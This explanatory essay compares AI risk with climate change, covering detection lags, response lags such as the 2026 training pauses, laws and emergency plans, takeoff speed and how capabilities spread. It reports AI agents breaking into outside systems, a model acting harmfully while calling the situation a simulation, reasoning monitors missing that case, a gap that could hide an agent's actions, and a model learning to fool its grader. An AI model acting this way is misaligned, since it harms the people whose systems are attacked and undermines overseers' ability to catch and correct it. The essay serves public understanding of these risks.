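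In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did better, but they said that nothing was real, which was true in the simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do outside one. The models in the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research behaved better when they thought a situation was a test, whereas those in Anthropic's cases behaved worse when they believed, or at least claimed to believe, the same thing. When a model recognises a test, the results can therefore make it look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

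New monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably detected the behaviour when Anthropic tested them on the incidents. Other monitors, which check models' written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to classify the attack as only a simulation. This is a serious weakness in a method that depends on a model's own account of its actions.

Anthropic was examining its own models, and it learned where to look only because they had already broken into real systems. It has since added tests for these faults and expects that other gaps remain. Nobody has yet shown that developers can reliably achieve a negative detection lag, as described earlier in the hidden case, for flaws that arise by accident.

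### Damage in many small steps

A latent flaw is a defect in one system, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, considers harm that no single system causes. The paper contrasts *decisive* risk, which dominates discussion of AI catastrophes, with *accumulative* risk. Decisive risk involves a sudden event, such as a takeover by a system far more capable than people. In accumulative risk, many lesser harms, such as manipulation, insecure computers, economic disruption and the loss of public trust, gradually weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived.

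In the ball-and-hollow picture, each harm makes the hollow a little shallower, so a smaller push is enough to send the ball over the rim. Investigators might blame the final shock for the collapse, even though earlier harms had done most of the damage. The detection lag would then be very long, because people would have seen each harm without recognising their combined effect.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one way AI harms could build up slowly. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do this work more cheaply, organisations that keep employing people will tend to lose to those that don't. People will then have less bargaining power, and their interests will count for less.

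The process can reinforce itself. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence the law, and a state that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with countries funded by oil revenue, which often need little from their citizens and give them little say. All of this can happen without any AI system disobeying. The researchers fear that people could eventually have too little influence left to regain what they had lost, and this point of no return would have no obvious date.

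One objection is that people would still own the machines and have the vote. If AI systems do what their owners and users ask, people could get expert advice from them, notice their own loss of influence and stop it. Pensioners, for example, keep their income and political power without doing paid work. A supporter of the argument can reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that no company or country wants to be the only one to hold back. The main disagreement is over whether legal rights would still protect people who are no longer needed, and there are few close historical parallels.

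A different objection to Kasirzadeh's account is that societies also repair damage. A scandal over manipulation or insecure software, for example, may lead to better rules. As with the bathtub, accumulation is dangerous only if new harm outpaces repair. The theory is also hard to disprove, because almost any bad news about AI could count as evidence for it unless its supporters say in advance what they would measure and what result would change their minds. Neither work provides measurements showing that the process is under way.

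Measurement would take time even with a good indicator. Suppose a hospital tracks how well its doctors perform a task without help. Their skill declines by b points a year, while the yearly figure also varies at random by about σ points. By a common rule of thumb, a trend stands out once it is twice as large as its statistical uncertainty. The number of yearly readings, n, must then satisfy

n³ − n > 48 × (σ/b)²

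A faster decline in doctors' skill can be detected sooner but still do more damage before then. If skill falls by one point a year and the random variation is three points, the hospital needs eight yearly readings to be sure of the decline, and the doctors have lost seven points by the last one. If skill falls by three points a year, the hospital needs only four readings, but the doctors have lost nine points by then.

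*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) measured something close to this at four centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious spots on the screen, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

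Before the AI system was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 per cent. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, although the true effect could be small. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may have come to rely on the system to direct their attention, and so searched less carefully without it.

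The study cannot prove that this is what happened, because the centres were not randomly assigned to receive the AI system and the patients before and after were different people. The centres also carried out more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including the AI-assisted ones, against 795 in the first), so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is too short to tell whether the decline would continue, level off or disappear with practice. The finding is a reason to run a longer, randomised study, but it is weak evidence about other tasks or about doctors who train with AI from the start.

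The centres could detect a decline only because they had records from before AI was introduced and still performed some examinations without it. In a hospital that uses AI for every patient, detection rates may stay high while unaided skill falls. The loss would then stay hidden and first harm patients when the system fails.

### Who can see the evidence

Warming leaves a physical record that many people can read independently. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so stations in different countries can measure its rise and check one another's results. Weather services, ships and satellites record the temperature, and old ice preserves air from before measurements began. Scientists can learn that the planet is warming without access to any company's archives. This record doesn't guarantee quick recognition. People argued for decades about the cause of the warming and how serious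 it was, though they could at least argue over the same data.

Most of the evidence of the AI breaches was in the developers' own files. OpenAI has told more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and is still examining about 50 petabytes of data, which it expects to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. Bot Mutiny reports that the company puts the cost at over $500,000 a day. At that rate, three months would cost more than $45 million. A smaller developer might not be able to afford such a search, and one that had deleted its records could not do it.

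Outsiders can find some of the evidence. The research group Transluce identified three more episodes in May and June in which AI agents had probed websites, including the University of New Mexico's digital library, for weaknesses. According to Diario TI, Transluce saw no sign that the agents had broken in and could directly link only two of the episodes to a group of agents attributed to OpenAI. Traces on a victim's server may show that something happened without showing whose model did it or why.

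A latent flaw is even harder to observe from outside. Before it causes harm, it exists only as a pattern in the model's weights, and even the developer, with access to all the weights, cannot simply read from them what the model will do in a new situation. If a company keeps the weights secret, other researchers can only converse with the model, like the team that failed to find the hidden objective.

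A developer that keeps full records can rerun a model from any point and change one detail at a time, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This makes AI evidence better than climate evidence in one respect, since climate scientists have only one Earth and must run such experiments in simulations. Recording can also make detection almost immediate. According to IT-Online, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare intrusion and alerted staff to review it urgently. If so, detection could have taken hours instead of up to 54 days, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim.

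Outsiders currently need the developers' consent to scrutinize such claims. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four breaches for an initial eight weeks. METR will have wide access to records, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

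## How long people take to respond, and how much changes meanwhile

Once people know what is causing a harm, they still have to agree on a remedy and put it into effect. This response lag can last minutes if software stops an action automatically, or decades if countries have to negotiate a treaty and rebuild their power systems. A lag of the same length does more damage when the danger is growing faster.

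### Treaties, power plants and cars

Governments adopted the United Nations climate convention in May 1992 and the Paris Agreement more than 23 years later, in December 2015. In between, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for industrial countries, but it took over seven years to enter into force, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target. Despite these agreements, world emissions have not yet fallen, and people still emit about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

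The temperature stops rising only when emissions fall to about zero, and the response lag lasts until then. Much of it depends on how long machines last. A coal-fired power plant typically runs for about 40 years and a car for about 15. Suppose nobody builds another coal plant from today, and the existing ones are evenly spread in age. One in forty then closes each year, and before the last one closes,

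remaining emissions = present yearly emissions × lifetime/2

That is 20 years' worth of present emissions for the power plants and, on the same assumptions, seven and a half years' worth for petrol cars. Many coal plants in Asia are young, so the real figure for power is higher. Governments can close plants early, but the owners would lose expected income and so have a reason to resist. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o in about a day because it didn't have to wait for any machines to wear out.

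### The pauses of 2026

AI companies responded to the breaches of 2026 much faster than governments responded to climate change, mostly by pausing part of their own work. When OpenAI learned in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers. For two weeks it also paused training its latest models intended for release with *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August but kept holding back some smaller experiments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

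On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its new model Astra, roughly the ability to break into many well-protected systems without human guidance. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

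In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. OpenAI disclosed it only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company now trains these models without internet access and intends to do so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

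Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after finding its own breaches in July. It also stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this had resumed by 31 August, when the company published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 30 November it announced a delay to *pretraining*, the long and expensive first stage in which a new model learns from a huge amount of data.

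| Company | What it paused | When work stopped | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After the July attack | After two weeks; largest run on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | After the July discoveries | Mostly by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |
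| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Before it began, in November | January at the earliest |

The response lag ends when a pause begins, so the length of the pause is a separate measure. A pause helps only if people use it to repair something. OpenAI used its 11-day pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service still connected in some way to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company fixed these flaws, but outsiders have checked only part of its defences. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a trial review earlier in the year had found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they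 had not verified this.

Anthropic's delay is even harder to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), presented it as a first step towards rules for the whole industry and said no incident had prompted it. The company postponed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

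*Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training to start, or will see when it does start. In its share prospectus of 26 October, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. The blogger takes this as evidence that the delay is real, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but also as a reason to doubt that the November announcement was new.

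Competition helps explain why the pauses are short. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause if its models became more capable than it could control. OpenAI said its September pause had hurt it competitively and called for common standards so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. Amodei wants a law for much the same reason. He considers stopping AI development altogether neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

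### Where people slow the response down

Even a day may be too slow to respond to a breach in progress. OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious kind of alert, staff are supposed to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The agents that broke into Hugging Face averaged one action every 25 seconds, a pace that allows 144 actions in an hour. A response within an hour would still have come well before they gained administrator-level control, which took them 13 hours. OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Anthropic's newest monitor for hacking tests blocks an action before it happens and notifies a person afterwards, so the block does not wait for human judgement.

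Companies can also undo a mistake in training if they notice it soon, by going back to a saved copy of the model, which nobody can do with the atmosphere. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that its model Mythos Preview was learning to fool the system that graded its work. The company went back to a copy saved before the habit had formed and lost three days of training.

By spring, however, Anthropic was creating practice tasks for its models faster than it could check them. Software flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to judge each one, and the queue grew. In April the company froze all changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems in over 10 per cent of the tasks in use. Reviewers have sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, leaving faulty tasks in use for longer. As AI speeds up the rest of the work, the steps that still need a person make up a larger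 share of the response lag.

### Laws and reporting deadlines

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions with Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. The European Union's AI Act is one example of their actual speed. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, it became law in August 2024, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. The gap is long partly because the Commission acted early, before ChatGPT existed, but legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models halfway through.

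The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were also due to apply from August 2026. Legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponement took eight months from proposal to law, so European institutions can evidently move faster than they did on the original Act, at least when the change gives companies more time.

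Reporting deadlines are much shorter:

- California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours.
- The EU's AI Act gives makers of high-risk systems between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm. A voluntary code for the most capable general-purpose models uses the same range.

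A deadline of this kind starts only when a company discovers an incident. OpenAI had recorded the breach of Australia's Medicare portal by 12 August, so a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August and a 72-hour limit by 15 August, but neither would have shortened the weeks before discovery. The three laws might not have helped Australia anyway, because they require reports to public authorities at home, not to a victim abroad, and California's mainly covers death, injury and the risk of catastrophe.

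Legislators could save more time with the automatic rules that Bengio and colleagues proposed, which would also relax if AI progress slowed. Until such laws exist, the researchers want companies to say which safety measures they will take if they find specific dangerous abilities. These commitments work only if tests detect those abilities, and they cannot cover dangers nobody thought to list.

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measures, and found limited optimism about whether the measures were feasible. The survey is also a small example of the lag it deals with, since the specialists answered in January and February 2025 and the results appeared 13 months later.

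International agreement usually takes longer than national law. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore suggests that it may be good to start with national rules, even though the group's larger plan puts international coordination first. However, national rules leave developers in other countries free to continue.

### Plans for an AI emergency

An emergency plan shortens the response lag by settling in advance who acts and on what evidence. For AI, much of this is unsettled. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, studied cases in which people can no longer adequately restrain an AI system that acts on its own. Their report for RAND, an American research institute, found no agreement on which warning signs matter and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency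 response. Without a threshold, officials would have to debate whether an incident was an emergency before responding to it.

The report recommends that developers set rules for raising the alarm, practise them regularly, and prepare containment that is "rapid and flexible". Its recommendations don't define "rapid" in hours. Such a plan needs specific time limits, like OpenAI's two half-hour limits, so that staff can practise meeting them and outsiders can ask whether they were met. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. In that case, responding quickly can't make up for a long delay in detection.

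Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. Response plans are worth having if control is recoverable, but after the point of no return, the only useful measures are those people took beforehand to limit the systems an AI could attack. Officials may not know during an incident which kind they face.

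Some governments have begun to prepare. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In the United States, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to such threats, using methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of an exercise in which participants played the president's most senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Exercises can expose confusion about who is in charge, but they leave out most of the delay in detecting a crisis when players know that one is coming.

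Existing international bodies may be able to act without a new treaty. Chatham House, a British policy institute, gives the example of the Financial Stability Board, whose arrangements for coordinating in a financial crisis could extend to one caused by AI. This would save years of negotiation when an emergency falls within a body's existing powers. The approach is less suited to a loss of control over an AI system, because no comparable body is already responsible for dealing with one.

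### What a delay costs when the danger grows

If a danger doubles at regular intervals, a delay multiplies it:

danger after the delay = danger now × 2^(delay/doubling time)

Suppose a new kind of fraud harms 10 people a month when police first recognise it, and a law against it takes effect two years later. If the fraud stays at that level, it harms 240 people in those two years. If it doubles every four months, it harms about 3,640. Bringing the law into effect four months sooner would spare 40 people in the steady case, a sixth of the total. In the growing case it would spare about 1,850, or half, because the fraud harms the most people in the last months of the delay.

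The best-known measure of AI growth is the length of task a model can complete. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this length doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. The table uses a four-month doubling time to show how much task length would grow during different response lags.

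| Response | Time taken | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert and review | 1 hour | 0.02% |
| New York's reporting deadline | 72 hours | 2% |
| California's usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 9% |
| Postponement of the EU's high-risk duties | 16 to 24 months | 16-fold to 64-fold |

Now suppose people postpone action by two years in both fields. In the climate case, emissions stay at their present level for two more years before they start to fall along the path originally planned. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by 0.45 °C, so the delay adds

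2 × 42 × 0.45/1,000 ≈ 0.04 °C

If emissions stay the same, each two-year delay would add 0.02 to 0.05 °C of warming, based on the IPCC's likely range for warming per tonne.

At a doubling time of four months, AI task length doubles six times in two years, a 64-fold increase. At METR's full-series figure of 196 days, it grows about 13-fold, and at 89 days nearly 300-fold. Task length after two years depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent results by up to 20 per cent. At a doubling time of four months, growth makes up that difference in less than six weeks.

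These results do not show that delay is worse for AI than for the climate, because one is a temperature and the other a ratio, and neither measures damage. The length of the tasks a model can do doesn't measure danger either, since a model that can do a month of bookkeeping may be harmless, and stealing a password may take only minutes. The danger also depends on what a model tends to do, what it can access and how well other people defend themselves.

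METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours, and the strongest model it measured in spring 2026 was already at that limit. Sixty-four times 16 hours is 1,024 hours, or about half a year of full-time work, and METR could not confirm with its current tasks whether a model had reached that length. The comparison still shows how differently the consequences of delay build up. Each year of steady emissions adds about as much warming as the year before, while each year of steady doubling adds more to task length than all the earlier years combined.

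### Whether AI could speed up its own development

The calculation assumes a constant doubling time, but that time might shorten if AI takes over the research that improves AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three speeds at which AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. His slow takeoff lasts longer than the one in the definition quoted earlier, which takes only years.

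| Takeoff | Duration | Time for a response |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Enough for new laws, treaties and institutions |
| Moderate | Months or years | Some, but mostly for existing institutions and prepared plans |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost none beyond safeguards already in place |

If future treaties and laws take as long as the Paris Agreement and the AI Act did, only a slow takeoff would leave time for a treaty, and a moderate one might end before a new law took effect. Pauses like those of 2026 would fit within a moderate takeoff. In a fast takeoff, even OpenAI's one-hour response could be too slow.

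Bostrom described the speed with a ratio:

rate of improvement = effort put into improving the system/resistance to improvement

While people supply most of the effort to improve an AI system, that effort grows only as fast as they can hire and train more researchers. Once the system supplies most of it, each improvement also increases the effort available for the next. If the system stays equally hard to improve, its capability then grows exponentially. Growth is faster if improvement gets easier, and progress slows if improvement gets harder quickly enough.

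A feedback loop could run fastest in software, because better programs need no new factories. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and software efficiency doubles r times whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and r is 2, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If r is 0.5, the next two take 24 and 48 months, so progress slows.

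The dispute therefore depends largely on whether r is above 1 and stays there. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training methods have improved 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months. Research effort was also growing, so r can't be calculated from this figure alone. Easy ideas may run out, which would lower r. Many ideas also need large experiments, and better software can only partly replace the chips those experiments require. Supporters of the feedback argument can answer that AI researchers might waste fewer experiments by choosing them better.

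The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's figures show rapid automation. According to a summary by Fudan University, by May Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company added to its own programs, and engineers were adding about eight times as much code per quarter as in the same period of 2024. Anthropic estimates in its R&D Automation Index that the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

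Yet Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings for the index. But even if both figures are right, they are compatible with a modest speed-up. If Claude did its share of the research in no time and people took as long as before over the rest, then

speed-up = 1/(1 − share done by AI)

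Automating 26 per cent of research would make it about 1.35 times as fast. Automating 50 per cent would make it twice as fast, and 90 per cent ten times as fast. This is a rough model, since people can supervise several AI tasks at once and Claude may do work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. But it explains why a company could automate a quarter of its research without much visible acceleration, and why the lack of visible acceleration offers little reassurance about the next few years.

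To slow this loop slightly, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when the driver ought to stop.

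He assumes, optimistically in his view, that a runaway process would still need six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, less than OpenAI and the Australian authorities took to find and confirm the breach of the Medicare portal. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, enough for many company decisions and perhaps an emergency law, but not for a law like the AI Act. A fixed wait matters more as development speeds up, since 14 days would add little to a generation that takes a year but double the length of one that takes two weeks. Its weakness is that older models can keep helping with the research while the newest one is held back.

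## What continues after AI development stops

The question behind the zero emissions commitment (ZEC) also applies to AI. How much would the effects of AI still change if every developer stopped training models more capable than the best existing one? Researchers have no agreed measure for the result of this thought experiment. The climate question can be answered by tracking temperature, but after a halt in AI development, the number of people with access to a capability, the performance of the models and the damage they cause could all change at different rates.

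What continues also depends on the kind of halt. The one imagined here stops only the leading developers, so others can keep training models until they catch up. A stricter halt would end all training, and capabilities would then spread mainly through copies of existing models. Climate scientists had to distinguish constant greenhouse gas concentrations from zero emissions for much the same reason.

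### How a capability reaches more people

The *diffusion lag* is the time between the first system having a capability and that capability becoming widely available. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains the spread by improvements in efficiency, which let developers get the same performance from less computing power. The *access effect* of these improvements is that developers with smaller budgets can train models that only the richest could afford before. The *performance effect* is that every developer gets better performance from the same budget. So by the time a developer with a moderate budget acquires a capability, the leaders can train something substantially better.

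A halt would stop the leaders from using the performance effect, but the access effect would continue as long as people kept finding more efficient methods. If efficiency improves by a constant factor each year, then

diffusion lag = ln(original cost/affordable cost)/ln(yearly improvement)

Bengio and colleagues estimated a 2.5-fold yearly improvement. At that rate, a capability that first cost $100 million to train would cost about $10 million after 2.5 years and about $1 million after five.

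In practice, most people don't have to wait that long, because they don't have to train a model themselves. Once one developer publishes a model's weights, anyone else can use it for the price of running it. The developers of these *open-weight* models often have large budgets, and they can also train new models on the output of the leading developers' models, which is called *distillation*.

### Measurements of the lag

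To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose weights are private, researchers take an open model's test score and look up when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights came out on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag for the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days. The true lags may be longer, because companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

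Other groups use different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of that index for hacking alone. Two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), and the British AI Security Institute (AISI), run tests of their own. AISI published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

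| Measurement | Open-weight models | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |

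Even for one model, the lag depends on the task. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap in hacking skills had narrowed.

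AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. The results also don't show whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an early test of a newer open model, found its hacking ability significantly below that of the latest closed models.

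General estimates of how far open models lag range from three to eight months, partly because some tests make the gap look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that also applies to Epoch's index, its four-month gap would become nearly eight months, close to CAISI's estimate of eight.

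Governments and companies can also change the lag. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, might fall up to nine months behind. The United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and American developers had made distillation harder. If such barriers remained after a halt, they would slow the spread, but other models would probably still catch up because the leading ones would no longer be improving.

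A large open-weight model is free to download but may need a rack of expensive chips to run, so its capabilities take longer to reach ordinary computers. According to an August 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. If that trend continued after a halt, home computers could run models as good as today's best about a year later.

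### Getting more from existing models

People can also improve a model after its main training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five ways of doing this:

- giving the model tools, such as a web browser
- writing better prompts
- adding software that organises the model's work, for example by splitting a task into steps
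- generating several answers and choosing the best
- generating new data for further training.

To match the improvement from most of these methods, the original training would have needed more than five times as much computing power, and for some methods more than 20 times. Further training on a specific task typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. If a model cost $100 million to train, less than $1 million of further training might therefore make it as good at some tasks as a model that cost $500 million.

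The figures come from published results for 2023 models. Each method helps with some tasks more than others, so the gains don't simply multiply. Companies now build many of these methods into a model before release, which may leave less for others to add. But a halt on training large models would hardly affect this work, because so many people can do it. Davidson and colleagues expected the work to be hard to regulate for the same reason.

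A newer result shows how much a model's performance can depend on the budget for running it. Lyptus Research measured hacking ability by task length, much as METR does for software work. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1-hour tasks when it could process two million *tokens* (fragments of text) and 10.5-hour tasks when it could process ten million. This measure has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget matched about ten months of progress. The model had this ability from the start, but using it costs up to five times as much per attempt. More people will be able to afford it as running costs fall.

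Computing power would also keep growing after a halt, because chips already on order would still arrive. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. They don't count orders, so the amount of capacity already committed is unknown. As a rough estimate, if additions had always grown at this rate and then stayed at their latest level for a year, total capacity would rise by about 80 per cent over that year. Companies might cancel some orders if they could no longer train larger models. But a halt would immediately free the chips now used for that training, and companies could use them to run more copies of existing models or give each copy more computing power.

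Heavier use would also expose more latent flaws in deployed systems. A halt would not remove these flaws, and it could prolong some of them, because developers often fix a flaw by training a better model. If the halt allowed companies to retrain models without making them more capable, they could still fix the models they run themselves, but not the copies other people had downloaded.

### The case for using the interval

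The diffusion lag gives people some time to prepare. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, calls this time an *adaptation buffer*. The essay responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other criminals indefinitely. They wanted governments to track advanced chips, and developers to guard model weights and build in safeguards against misuse.

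Toner's main objection is that the cost of any fixed capability keeps falling. A government can watch the few companies able to train the most advanced models. But to keep a particular capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from everyone else, it has to watch more people every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and every landowner is a suspect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues that real nuclear controls were enforceable partly because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

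Toner would therefore use the buffer to strengthen defences. Her examples include training the operators of power and water systems, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) similarly want society to prepare for capabilities that will spread anyway, because restricting models becomes less feasible as they get cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues see such preparation as a complement to restrictions, and Toner also supports short delays before a model's release.

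The buffer can be longer than the diffusion lag, because it starts when people can clearly foresee a capability:

adaptation buffer = warning before the first system + diffusion lag

With three months' warning and a lag of four months, defenders have seven months. A developer can give them more time by publishing its model's weights later. The Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, Z.ai gave selected security partners access.

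Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has shown how much defenders can do in such an interval. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, with early access to Claude Mythos Preview, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026. That was about as many as it had fixed in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

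### Defences that take longer

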